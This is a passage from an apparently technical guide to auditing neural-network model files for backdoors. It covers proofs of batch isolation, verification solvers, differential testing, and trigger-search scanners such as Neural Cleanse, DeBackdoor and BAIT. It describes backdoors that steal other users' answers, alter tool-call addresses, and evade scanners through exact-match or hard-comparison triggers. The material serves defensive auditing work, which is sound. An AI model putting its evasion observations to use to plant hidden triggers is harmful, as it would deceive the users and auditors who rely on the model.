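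Quesma's later ranking of 26 models, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that a model can have a high detection rate without raising many false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 17%, while GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest reasoning setting found 46% with no false alarms. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what an AI reviewer can do now. The ranking also didn't test models on ONNX graphs, which have far fewer kinds of operation than machine code but much larger arrays of unexplained numbers.

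An auditor can use an AI reviewer without relying on its verdict. The reviewer can search a large graph for candidate branches and list the source of every operand at each merge point. A script can then check those sources against the file, log the operands and repeat the forced-value test.

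## Proving that one user's input cannot affect another's output

Tracing branches and forcing values can raise or lower suspicion, but neither proves that a backdoor is absent. An auditor can get that proof for one kind of backdoor, which lets one user's request read or change the answer to another user's. Such backdoors are possible because servers process several users' requests together.

A model server collects waiting requests, stacks them into one array and runs the model once. Engineers call this batching, and it keeps expensive hardware busy. If each request is a row of 1,000 numbers, a batch of eight is an 8 × 1,000 array. The server splits the output by row and returns each row to its sender. Ordinary layers treat every row separately, so one user's output should not depend on the other requests in the batch.

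However, the graph can reach the whole array, and an altered graph can move data from one row to another. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, by Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, describes three such attacks. A request that contains the trigger can receive another user's answer, replace that answer with its own, or push it in a chosen direction, such as toward a refusal. The first two work whenever the trigger appears, because the graph copies numbers between rows. The third is less reliable, but it can expose the other user's question by making the model repeat it.

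An auditor who tests a model with one request at a time can't detect leaks between requests, because each batch contains only one. Testing full batches would help only if one of the requests contained the trigger.

Some leaks between users happen without an attacker. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work on mixture-of-experts models in which each expert selects its tokens from the whole batch. One user's tokens can then displace another user's and change the second user's answer.

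### Labels in place of numbers

The property to prove is non-interference. Let F₁(x₁, x₂) be the output that user 1 receives when user 1 sends x₁ and user 2 sends x₂. Non-interference requires

F₁(x₁, x₂) = F₁(x₁, x₂′)

for every x₁, x₂ and x₂′, and the same for user 2's output. Running the model can check this for only a few choices of input. Küchler and colleagues wrote an open-source tool for ONNX files, the Batch Isolation Checker, that covers all of them by showing that no data from x₂ can reach user 1's output at all.

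The checker gives every array in the model a companion array of the same shape. For each number, the companion records whose data could have influenced it. The analysis has three stages:

1. The auditor identifies the dimension of each input that separates the users. The checker gives each user's part of the input that user's label, gives weights and other constants a neutral label, and notes which label each part of the output should have.
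2. The checker follows the graph from input to output and works out the labels of each operator's result from the labels of its inputs.
3. It compares the labels on the outputs with the expected ones. A single number with another user's label is enough to flag the model.

Most second-stage rules are simpler than the operators they describe. A Relu leaves labels unchanged. An addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds, and a matrix multiplication or convolution combines the labels of all the numbers that contribute to each result. A reshape moves the labels exactly as it moves the numbers. Operators that select data by index need their own rules. If the index is a stored constant, the checker can track where each element goes. If it depends on a user's data or a random number, a sound rule must allow for every element the operator could select.

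The checker doesn't need the trigger to detect a leak. If an operator selects between a user's own answer and another user's, the checker gives the result both labels regardless of the condition, so it detects the leak even in a dormant branch. It also checks every output of the graph, including an updated key-value cache, so an attacker can't evade it by storing another user's data there for the next run.

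### Why two numbers are enough

A complete record would list every user who could have influenced a number. With 64 users there are 2⁶⁴ possible lists, and the checker would need one for each number in each array. But it only has to distinguish data that depends on nobody, on one user, or on several. Küchler and colleagues therefore keep just the smallest and largest label, plus a flag for values that came from a random-number operator. The rule for combining two pairs is

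(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

User 1's data has the label (1, 1) and user 2's has (2, 2). Mixing them gives (min(1, 2), max(1, 2)) = (1, 2), which signals a leak. Weights have the label (+∞, −∞). Multiplying user 1's data by a weight gives (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1), so weights don't change the label of a user's data.

The smallest and largest user labels in a list are enough to detect a leak. When two lists merge, the new minimum is the smaller of the two old minimums and the new maximum is the larger of the two old maximums, so the pair stays correct however many operators the data passes through. The list contains one user if the two labels are equal and at least two if they differ. For example, the lists {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} both become (1, 3). The checker can't tell whether user 2 was involved, but it reports a leak in either case.

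Combining pairs can lower the first number or raise the second, but never the reverse, so later arithmetic can't turn (1, 2) back into (1, 1). This occasionally causes a false alarm. For example, x₁ + (x₂ − x₂) carries (1, 2) even though it always equals x₁ for ordinary numbers.

### A batch of two

Suppose user 1 sends (1, 2) and user 2 sends (3, 4). A layer multiplies each row by a weight matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). User 1's first result is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, and its label is

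(1, 1) ⋆ (+∞, −∞) ⋆ (1, 1) ⋆ (+∞, −∞) = (1, 1)

The next operator finds the smallest number in the whole batch, and another subtracts it from every number:

| Step | User 1's numbers | Label | User 2's numbers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Matrix multiplication | (2, 7) | (1, 1) | (6, 15) | (2, 2) |
| Minimum over the batch | 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 2) |
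| Subtraction | (0, 5) | (1, 2) | (4, 13) | (1, 2) |

The matrix multiplication keeps the users' data separate, but the minimum mixes it, so both outputs get the wrong label. User 1's input does affect user 2's output. If user 1 sends (4, 2) instead, their row after the multiplication is (8, 10) and the minimum rises to 6. User 2 then receives (0, 9) instead of (4, 13) for the same request. If the operator had taken a separate minimum for each row, the labels would have stayed at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model would have passed.

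### The checker on 1,680 public files

Küchler and colleagues tried the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face that held 546 repositories in May 2025. They left out 27 because of their licenses. Many of the remaining 519 offered the same model in several number formats, so the researchers kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. That left 1,680 files, about a terabyte in total.

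| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leakage | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leakage found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 62.5% |

A file could drop out before getting a verdict. ONNX's own checker could reject it, or some array sizes could remain unknown after the researchers had fixed the input sizes. The model might not use batching, or it might contain an operator for which the Batch Isolation Checker had no rule. Not all of the 1,050 files are suspect, because a model that doesn't process users' inputs together has no other user's data to leak.

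The 269 leaks were unintended and came from one operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. It converts numbers to 8-bit integers while the model runs, and chooses the scale from the smallest and largest values in the entire array, including other users' rows. If the values in a batch run from 0 to 2.55, dividing that range into 255 steps gives a scale of 0.01, and a value of 1.23 stays 1.23. If another user's request raises the largest value to 25.5, the scale becomes 0.1 and 1.23 is rounded to 1.2. The other user's data changes the calculation only by a rounding error, and Küchler and colleagues think the leak may be hard to exploit. An auditor who finds this operator should report a loss of isolation rather than a backdoor.

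Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes to check on a server with 32 virtual processors and no graphics card. Leaking models took longer than others because the checker wrote more log entries. A model server's operator would need to run the check only once for each model version and input size, before deployment.

### What the proof assumes

Each proof holds for one fixed set of input sizes. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at a particular size, so Küchler and colleagues say every variant in production needs its own check. A language model that accepts prompts of 1 to 4,096 tokens would need 4,096 checks for each batch size, or four if the server pads every prompt to one of four standard lengths.

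The checker also can't handle a model whose array sizes depend on the users' data, such as an object detector that outputs as many boxes as it finds. New operators keep appearing, and the checker needs a rule for each one.

The proof covers only the graph and assumes that the surrounding software works correctly. The compiler must translate the graph faithfully, which an attacker may have prevented. The server must return each row to the right user and keep each user's cache separate between runs. It also must not choose a user's position in the batch based on their input, because the position would then carry information about that input. The proof doesn't cover timing either. If one user's request slows down the whole batch, other users can learn something from the delay even though their outputs are unaffected.

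A backdoor that acts only on the sender's own request passes the check. The backdoor in the altered camera model uses only the sender's picture and stored constants, so if a batch contained two people's pictures, the first person's data would carry the label (1, 1) throughout. The labels can't expose this backdoor because a user's output is supposed to depend on that user's input.

### Searching for a triggering input

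Ruling out that kind of backdoor requires reasoning about the numbers themselves. A solver takes a network, a range of permitted inputs and a property that the output should have, then searches for an input that breaks the property. A definite result is either such an input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists in the range (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). The most common property is local robustness, which requires the model to give the same class to every input within a small distance of a chosen example.

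This problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs. A solver can start with bounds from methods like interval arithmetic or CROWN, but if the bounds are too loose, it has to split the problem into two cases. One assumes that the input to a certain ReLU is negative and the other that it is positive, which makes that ReLU simple to analyze. Thirty undecided ReLUs could require 2³⁰ cases, or just over a billion.

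*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which the leading solvers competed. The largest was VGGNet16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers had just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one kind of normalization to make verification manageable. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that a solver succeeded on it.

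Parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the solver's working memory can far exceed the model's size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that a network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights required about 1.5 gigabytes of variables for the solver's bounds. They proved a property of an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, but only because the initial bounds were tight enough to avoid any splitting.

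For an auditor, the range of inputs is a bigger problem than the size of the network. The vision transformer tasks let each color value change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A visible sticker changes the picture far more, so a proof for that range doesn't cover it. The auditor could instead let the pixels in an 8 × 8 patch take any values, but the patch has 57 × 57 = 3,249 possible positions on a 64 × 64 picture. At the competition's limit of 100 seconds for each transformer task, checking them all could take 90 hours for one picture and would still miss a trigger made of scattered pixels.

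Backdoors also tend to contain operations that solvers handle badly. One set of competition tasks came from a system that uses one network's prediction to choose which second network to run. Kaulen and colleagues report that this switch was inconvenient or impossible for the solvers to handle, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace it. An auditor can't replace the switch, because it may be the backdoor.

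Including rounding errors makes the problem harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that analyze a network's program code with its actual computer arithmetic. In its tests, the tools solved only a single-digit percentage of the tasks involving whole networks, and networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what they could handle.

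### Proving that two models agree

An auditor with a reference model could try to prove that the candidate always gives the same answer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that deciding whether two networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete. Anyone can confirm a disagreement by running both networks on the input, but there is no known efficient way to prove that no such input exists. Joining the two networks and giving them to an ordinary solver works poorly, because the approximation errors in both add up. Bounding the difference between the networks layer by layer helps prove some forms of equivalence, but in the paper's experiments it didn't help prove that two networks always choose the same class.

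Batch isolation is a property of two runs in which user 1's input stays the same and user 2's changes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar property, that any two nearby inputs to a network give nearby outputs. Its method improves the bounds by splitting cases according to the sign of the difference between the runs. The 817 test problems came from small benchmarks, such as aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits, and the method can still raise false alarms. The Batch Isolation Checker avoids these calculations because it checks only whether data can get from one user to another, not how much effect it has. The scalability barriers that Childress and colleagues describe for formal verification apply much more to solvers than to label checking.

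Comparing two graphs can also scale well if both are supposed to do the same arithmetic in different forms. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes EMERGE, which compares versions of a language model from two software libraries. It first pairs their inputs and weights. If the same operator receives equal inputs in both graphs, its outputs must also be equal. Where the operators differ, EMERGE looks for intermediate values that matched during a run and proposes a general rule to explain the match, for example that two ways of splitting an array are equivalent. It checks the rule before using it, and continues until it reaches the outputs.

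| Question | Largest case reported | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Can one user's data reach another's output? (Küchler and colleagues) | Largest of the 1,680 ONNX files | Under 30 minutes |
| Does a small change to an input alter the answer? (Kaulen and colleagues) | 138 million parameters, attempted | At most 6 hours for a whole set of tasks |
| Do two implementations do the same arithmetic? (Zhan and colleagues) | 12 billion parameters | About 6 minutes |

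*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports similar speed for another tool, Scalify, which checked versions of Llama-3 and Mixtral that split the work across several processors. The checks finished within a few minutes on a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

EMERGE's verdict is weaker than a full proof, though. A solver can prove EMERGE's rules about rearranging arrays, but its rules about complex operators only have to pass tests on random inputs. A rule that equates an ordinary layer with the same layer plus a dormant branch could pass those tests, since random inputs almost never contain the trigger. The tool also missed three of 13 known bugs, two of them in branches that its inputs hadn't activated. Zhan and colleagues label each rule as formally verified or only tested, and make the list available for inspection.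 An auditor should review the tested rules and reject any that allow an operator with no counterpart in the reference graph.

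## Testing for behaviour that appears only on certain inputs

Solvers can't rule out a trigger across everything a model might receive, so the auditor also has to run the model and look for one. If a reference model is available, the auditor can run a differential test, which gives the candidate and reference models the same inputs and compares their outputs. Otherwise, the auditor has to judge the candidate's outputs alone, for example by looking for a small input change that pushes the model toward the same answer on many different inputs.

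### Setting the tolerance

Both models need the same input processing, batch size, runtime version and number format. The auditor should compare the raw scores, called logits, that each model produces before the program picks a label or samples a word. As in the forced-value tests, a branch can change the scores without changing the highest-scoring class.

Two honest copies of a model can still differ slightly, because computers round after each operation and different hardware or settings can change the order of operations. *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of AI chips, uses a common rule for ignoring such differences. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats two outputs a and b as equal if

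|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|

For a reference score of 3.4, the permitted difference is 0.00084, so 3.4003 passes and 3.41 fails.

These constants suit that comparison of chips, but an auditor can get better ones by comparing the reference with itself. Identical runs aren't enough for this. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026), which tests neural networks that approximate power-grid calculations, found no difference in 3,456 identical repeats, but found average differences of up to 2.24 × 10⁻⁷ when the number of processor threads changed from one to six. The auditor should therefore vary the threads, batch size and hardware, then set the tolerance slightly above the largest difference that appears.

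Before running the candidate, the power-grid audit set two limits, 10⁻⁶ for the average difference and 10⁻⁵ for the largest single difference. An auditor needs both because a backdoor may change only one class. If one score in 1,000 shifts by 0.001, the average difference is 10⁻⁶, exactly at its limit, but the largest difference is 100 times over its limit. Setting the limits in advance also prevents the auditor from loosening them to fit the candidate's results.

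### Telling rounding from a jump

If a difference is only slightly above the tolerance, the auditor can rerun both models with 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers. Suppose the models differ by 0.000003 at 32 bits. At 64 bits, a rounding error should almost vanish, while a real difference in the arithmetic should stay near 0.000003. The power-grid audit used this test on 53 combinations of model and check. The difference fell below the much stricter 64-bit limits in 36 of them and changed by at most 0.022% in the other 17. A difference that remains may still be harmless, because two exporters may have stored slightly different constants.

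A backdoor with a hard threshold usually produces no measurable difference between the two models on almost every input and a large one on a few. If the auditor finds an image that produces a large difference, they can blend it gradually with a clean image and run both models at each step. Differences caused by rounding stay small throughout, but a conditional branch makes the difference jump when the blend crosses the threshold. Halving the interval around the jump 20 times locates the threshold to within about a millionth of the original distance. An ordinary classifier can also change its answer abruptly, but a faithful copy should do so at almost the same point as the reference. With text, the auditor can remove one word at a time until the difference disappears.

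Quantized models need more care. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) cites a test by Shin of one ONNX model on seven kinds of hardware. At full precision, the model's top prediction was the same on all of them. With 8-bit integers, the predictions matched only when two devices used the same integer code, although accuracy held up. The paper also cites work by Chen in which changed predictions clustered where the top two scores were close, and its own tests confirm this pattern only for conversions that preserve accuracy. A changed prediction means little if the top two scores are 3.41 and 3.40, but the auditor should trace the cause if they are 9 and 2.

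The auditor can trace this behaviour by comparing the outputs of paired operators from the input onward, as *Mind the Gap* does, and stopping at the first pair whose outputs differ. An extra branch often rejoins the model just before that point.

### How much random testing can prove

Suppose the models agree on all of n random inputs. If they actually disagree on a share p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

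(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After testing 10,000 inputs without a disagreement, the auditor can conclude that the disagreement rate is below about 0.03%. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still have up to about 300 disagreements each day.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the auditor samples from last month's customer photographs, the bound does not cover photographs to which an attacker has added a sticker. The attacker chooses when to supply the trigger, so how often it appears in ordinary data hardly matters.

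Sampling from every possible input doesn't solve the problem. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000³ possible three-token triggers, or about 3.3 × 10¹³. The table assumes that the auditor tests 1,000 triggers a second, in one prompt and at one position:

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 12 days |
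| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | About 1,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | About 33 million years |

Newer models often have larger vocabularies. With 256,000 tokens, testing every three-token trigger would take 512 times as long.

For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and asked contestants to find them. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work. The search for a trigger needs guidance, and an auditor with the exported file can get some from the model's graph.

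### Following the suspicious branch

If earlier inspection has found a conditional branch, the auditor should read its condition first. If the branch compares the input with stored token numbers, the auditor can use the model's tokenizer to turn those numbers back into text and put the text in a prompt. If the branch activates when a region's average brightness exceeds 0.9, the auditor can make two nearly identical pictures with that region at 0.89 and 0.91. A jump in the difference between the models from the first picture to the second confirms that a real input can activate the branch, which forcing a value by hand could not show.

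When a condition is too complicated to read, the auditor can search for inputs that make the dormant operand vary. The operand stays constant until the condition is met, so it is little help in guiding the search, but the values just before the comparison usually vary. The auditor can declare these values as extra outputs and keep the inputs that bring them closer to the threshold.

This can make the search much shorter. Suppose a condition needs three particular tokens, and the graph checks each one separately before combining the results. An auditor who sees only the final answer may have to try up to 32,000³ combinations. An auditor who sees each check can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 3 × 32,000 = 96,000 tests, or 96 seconds at the speed assumed above. The reduction is smaller if the graph combines the tokens before checking them, and a cryptographic condition could in theory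 eliminate it.

### Trying likely families of triggers

Without a suspicious branch, the auditor can test kinds of input that an attacker might plausibly choose. The numbers here are examples of a first pass:

| Family | What to vary | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | A white 4 × 4 square at every position on a 64 × 64 picture | 3,721 |
| Rare tokens | Each of 32,000 tokens, added to 20 prompts | 640,000 |
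| Dates | Every day from 1970 to 2050, in ten formats | 295,850 |
| Languages | 20 prompts in 100 languages | 2,000 |
| Lengths | Every prompt length from 1 to 4,096 tokens | 4,096 |
| Batch positions | One request in each of 64 places, with 20 sets of neighbors | 1,280 |

That makes about 947,000 tests, which would take 16 minutes at 1,000 a second. A large language model might process only ten a second, in which case they would take just over a day. But the number of tests grows quickly as the families expand. Allowing any black-and-white pattern in the 4 × 4 square raises the first row to 244 million tests.

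Testing one token at a time works better for trained backdoors than you would expect from the earlier table. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the whole vocabulary of image generators for tokens that activate backdoors in LoRAs, which are small add-on files of weights. The backdoors were often activated by fragments of the trigger and by other tokens that the model represents similarly, many of them close to the trigger in meaning or spelling. A backdoor written into the model's graph may not have this weakness, because it can check for exact token numbers.

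Triggers based on length or batch position are easy to overlook because the text can be ordinary. The Batch Isolation Checker from *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* can't detect a backdoor that acts on a user's own request only at a certain batch position. When testing positions, the auditor should run the reference in the same batches, because batching can change the rounding.

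Some triggers depend on the input's meaning. For example, any sign that the year is 2028 could activate a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a language model's internal values, knowing in advance what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor should therefore test several wordings of each date or situation.

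### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion asks what small change would make the model give a chosen answer on almost any input. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known version for image classifiers. They describe a trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives the colors, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

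If a pixel has the value 0.2, the pattern has 1 and the mask has 0.75, the new pixel is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. For each possible target class t, the method then looks for the pattern and mask that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification error, which is low when the model assigns the altered image to class t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ determines how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

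The method does this for every class and looks for one that needs an unusually small trigger. Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 90. The median size is 70. The distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and the median of these distances is 10. Dividing each distance by 1.4826 × 10 gives the class's anomaly index. The first class has an index of 3.9, above the cutoff of 2, so it is a likely target.

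In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours, and a faster version took 1.3 hours.

The recovered trigger may not look like the attacker's. In one model, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the picture, but it still worked. An auditor can conclude from a successful inversion that the model has a weakness, but not necessarily who put it there or what the original trigger looked like.

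Wang and colleagues find the mask and pattern by following gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the error. A hard comparison in the graph breaks this method. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a value v exceeds 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the output at 0, so the gradient through the comparison is zero. At 0.9 the output jumps, and the gradient is undefined.

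If a backdoor detects its trigger with a hard comparison, no gradient flows back through the detector. A gradient-based trigger search can then follow only the model's ordinary path, where it will probably find triggers about as large as those for a clean model. Neural Cleanse could therefore miss a graph backdoor. An element-wise selection causes the same problem because its gradient goes to the selected values and not to the condition. A smooth detector, such as one that ends in a sigmoid, has a gradient, but it may be too small to use. For a hard comparison, auditors can instead search for inputs that raise v, the value being compared.

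Text creates another difficulty, because a token can't change by a tiny amount. Some ordinary words also affect the output strongly and can be mistaken for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier toward "positive". Its method excludes such words from its trigger search.

### DeBackdoor's search

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find backdoor triggers without using gradients. The method is designed for an auditor who has a single model, can only run it, and has a small set of clean images. The auditor chooses a general kind of trigger, such as a patch, a faint overlay or a warp, and the program searches for a trigger of that kind.

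The natural measure of progress is the attack success rate, but it often doesn't change when a trigger gets slightly better. If the target's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while another class stays ahead, the attack still fails. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version. For each image, δ is the target's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and the image contributes

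1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

to the average. With λ = 10, improving δ from −0.4 to −0.1 raises the contribution from 0.02 to 0.27, although the ordinary success rate stays at zero. Their preferred λ of 0.6 can't reproduce their results from this formula, because δ is never above 1 and the contribution could then never exceed 0.65, yet they report averages above 0.99. An auditor who writes a new version of the program has to choose λ by experiment.

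The program searches for a trigger using simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes small changes, keeping every improvement and, early in the search, sometimes accepting a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. The experiments typically used 32 clean images and 10,000 steps, and each search took about a minute or less per class on one graphics card.

Popovic and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 clean and backdoored models from a public competition. It separated the two groups perfectly except among handwritten-digit models with patch triggers, where a random backdoored model scored above a random clean one about 90% of the time. Some of those patches were 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 picture, large enough to turn one digit into another. In a separate comparison across 24 combinations of model and trigger, the method detected between 74% and 100% of backdoored models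 and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones.

An auditor with a single model can't tell where to put the cutoff just from knowing that the test perfectly separates backdoored models from clean ones. Popovic and colleagues call 95% the standard threshold. When the trigger was a faint noise pattern, backdoored models trained on small color pictures averaged 75%, compared with 15.8% for clean ones. A 95% cutoff would miss many of those backdoors.

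The experiments also used trained backdoors, which tend to respond a little to a partial trigger. But if a graph backdoor checks for an exact match, the model's probabilities don't change until the whole trigger is present, so the smoothed score would be flat and simulated annealing would be little better than guessing.

### Two scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for a language model because the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token response alone has 32,000⁷ possibilities. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing search methods on a model with a known backdoor. All four ended with an error of about 4.5, while the true trigger and response gave an error of 0.1.

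BAIT searches for the response the attacker trained the model to give, instead of the trigger. Poisoned training repeats the response's words in the same order, so the model learns to continue the response after its first word even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts and measures how predictably the model continues.

In one test, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the scanner gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. It then checked the next word. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so the scanner chose "have". It averages these probabilities along the sentence to get a Q-score and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

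Shen and colleagues tested the BAIT scanner on 153 models. In the main comparison of 122 open models, the reported precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The scan took 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. BAIT also flagged three poisoned OpenAI models using only the probabilities that the company's interface returned. When the researchers trained models to evade the scanner, one scored 0.89, just below the cutoff, but the quality of its ordinary answers fell by a third.

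The method relies on the backdoor giving roughly the same response each time. It can also miss unusual triggers. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on models whose backdoors are triggered by input length, and BAIT flagged none of them.

Microsoft's scanner does try to recover the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models often memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Giving such a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message can make it write out those examples, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different generation settings, finds phrases that recur in the results, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

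score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when processing those words. In poisoned models, a trigger's words attend mainly to one another and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. H measures the randomness of the output, which falls when the backdoor forces a particular response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. A low score is suspicious. These weights are for backdoors with a fixed response, and the scanner uses different ones for insecure code. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

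| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trained to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for random inputs. Of the five missed models in the first row, two were missed because the trigger wasn't among the recurring phrases, and three because part of the attacker's response scored better than the trigger.

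Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. However, its last step uses one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so an auditor looking for any other behaviour would have to write a new test.

They also report that their scanner detected more backdoors than BAIT on the same families of models. BAIT's listed rates, such as 92.3% and 76.9%, are impossible with the stated 12 models per family. They match 12 and 10 out of 13, so the comparison may have included a model that the table doesn't count.

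Memorization may be less useful when the trigger is a theme rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the poisoned model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. This test used a single generation setting and covered only the idea behind the scanner, not the complete program.

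Flagging a poisoned model is easier than finding its trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) presents a benchmark for recovering triggers when the defender knows what harmful behavior to look for, and tests four methods on it. On a similar benchmark described in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

### What these scanners would miss in a graph

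Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from poisoning its weights, and says that Microsoft's scanner addresses poisoning. For tampered code, it recommends ordinary malware scanning, which Microsoft also sells. Both methods can miss a graph backdoor, since it may leave the weights unchanged and contain nothing that a malware scanner would recognize.

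Neither scanner's experiments include graph backdoors. If someone adds a branch that reads token numbers directly and leaves the weights unchanged, the way each signal arises suggests what an auditor would see:

| Signal | Would the graph backdoor produce it? |
|---|---|
| Memorized poisoning examples | No, because there was no poisoned training |
| A predictable response after its first word | No, unless the branch also reacts to the model's own output |
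| Unusual attention to the trigger | Usually not, because the detector bypasses attention |
| Activation by partial triggers | Not if the comparison is exact |
| Less random output | Yes, if the branch forces a response, but only once the trigger is present |
| Departure from the normal answer | Yes, with the same limitation |

The last two signals can confirm a trigger the auditor already suspects, but they don't help to find it. The wider evidence is also limited. Childress and colleagues point out that even the best detectors in TrojAI, a long-running series of backdoor-detection contests, have mainly been shown to work on poisoned data. Auditors should therefore treat a clean result from either scanner as evidence about the weights only.

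### Conversations and tool calls

A test with one prompt and one answer can't meet a trigger condition that takes several steps. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a trigger made of short strings spread across a conversation. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 suspicious phrases and five turns, there are 4,000 ways (20 × 20 × 10) to place one phrase in each of two turns, and 80,000 ways to place one in each of three.

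When an auditor compares a candidate model with the reference over a long conversation, rounding can make the models produce different words where two are nearly tied, and their inputs differ from then on. The auditor can avoid this by recording the reference's answers and feeding the same tokens to both models. Each model keeps its own key-value cache, and the auditor compares the logits and caches after every token. Comparing the caches can reveal backdoors that store a marker there before they act. The auditor should also let the candidate generate its own answers, since a backdoor's trigger may depend on words that only the candidate would produce.

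For tool calls, the auditor can replace each real tool with a program that returns prerecorded results, which makes the test repeatable and prevents a harmful call from reaching anything. The tests should cover complete sequences in which the model chooses a tool, writes its arguments, receives the result and continues. They should also include error messages, repeated calls and results that contain web addresses. The backdoor that Divyanshu built into Phi-4 changes an address inside a tool call, so a test that checked only the final reply could miss it. The auditor should compare each argument character by character, because one changed letter can send data to a different server.

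## Changes that leave the exported graph intact

A candidate can match its reference operator for operator and still behave differently when deployed in a product. Its weights may differ, a conversion or compiler may change the arithmetic, and the processor may round differently. The file can also contain instructions or whole programs that aren't part of the graph.

### Changed weights

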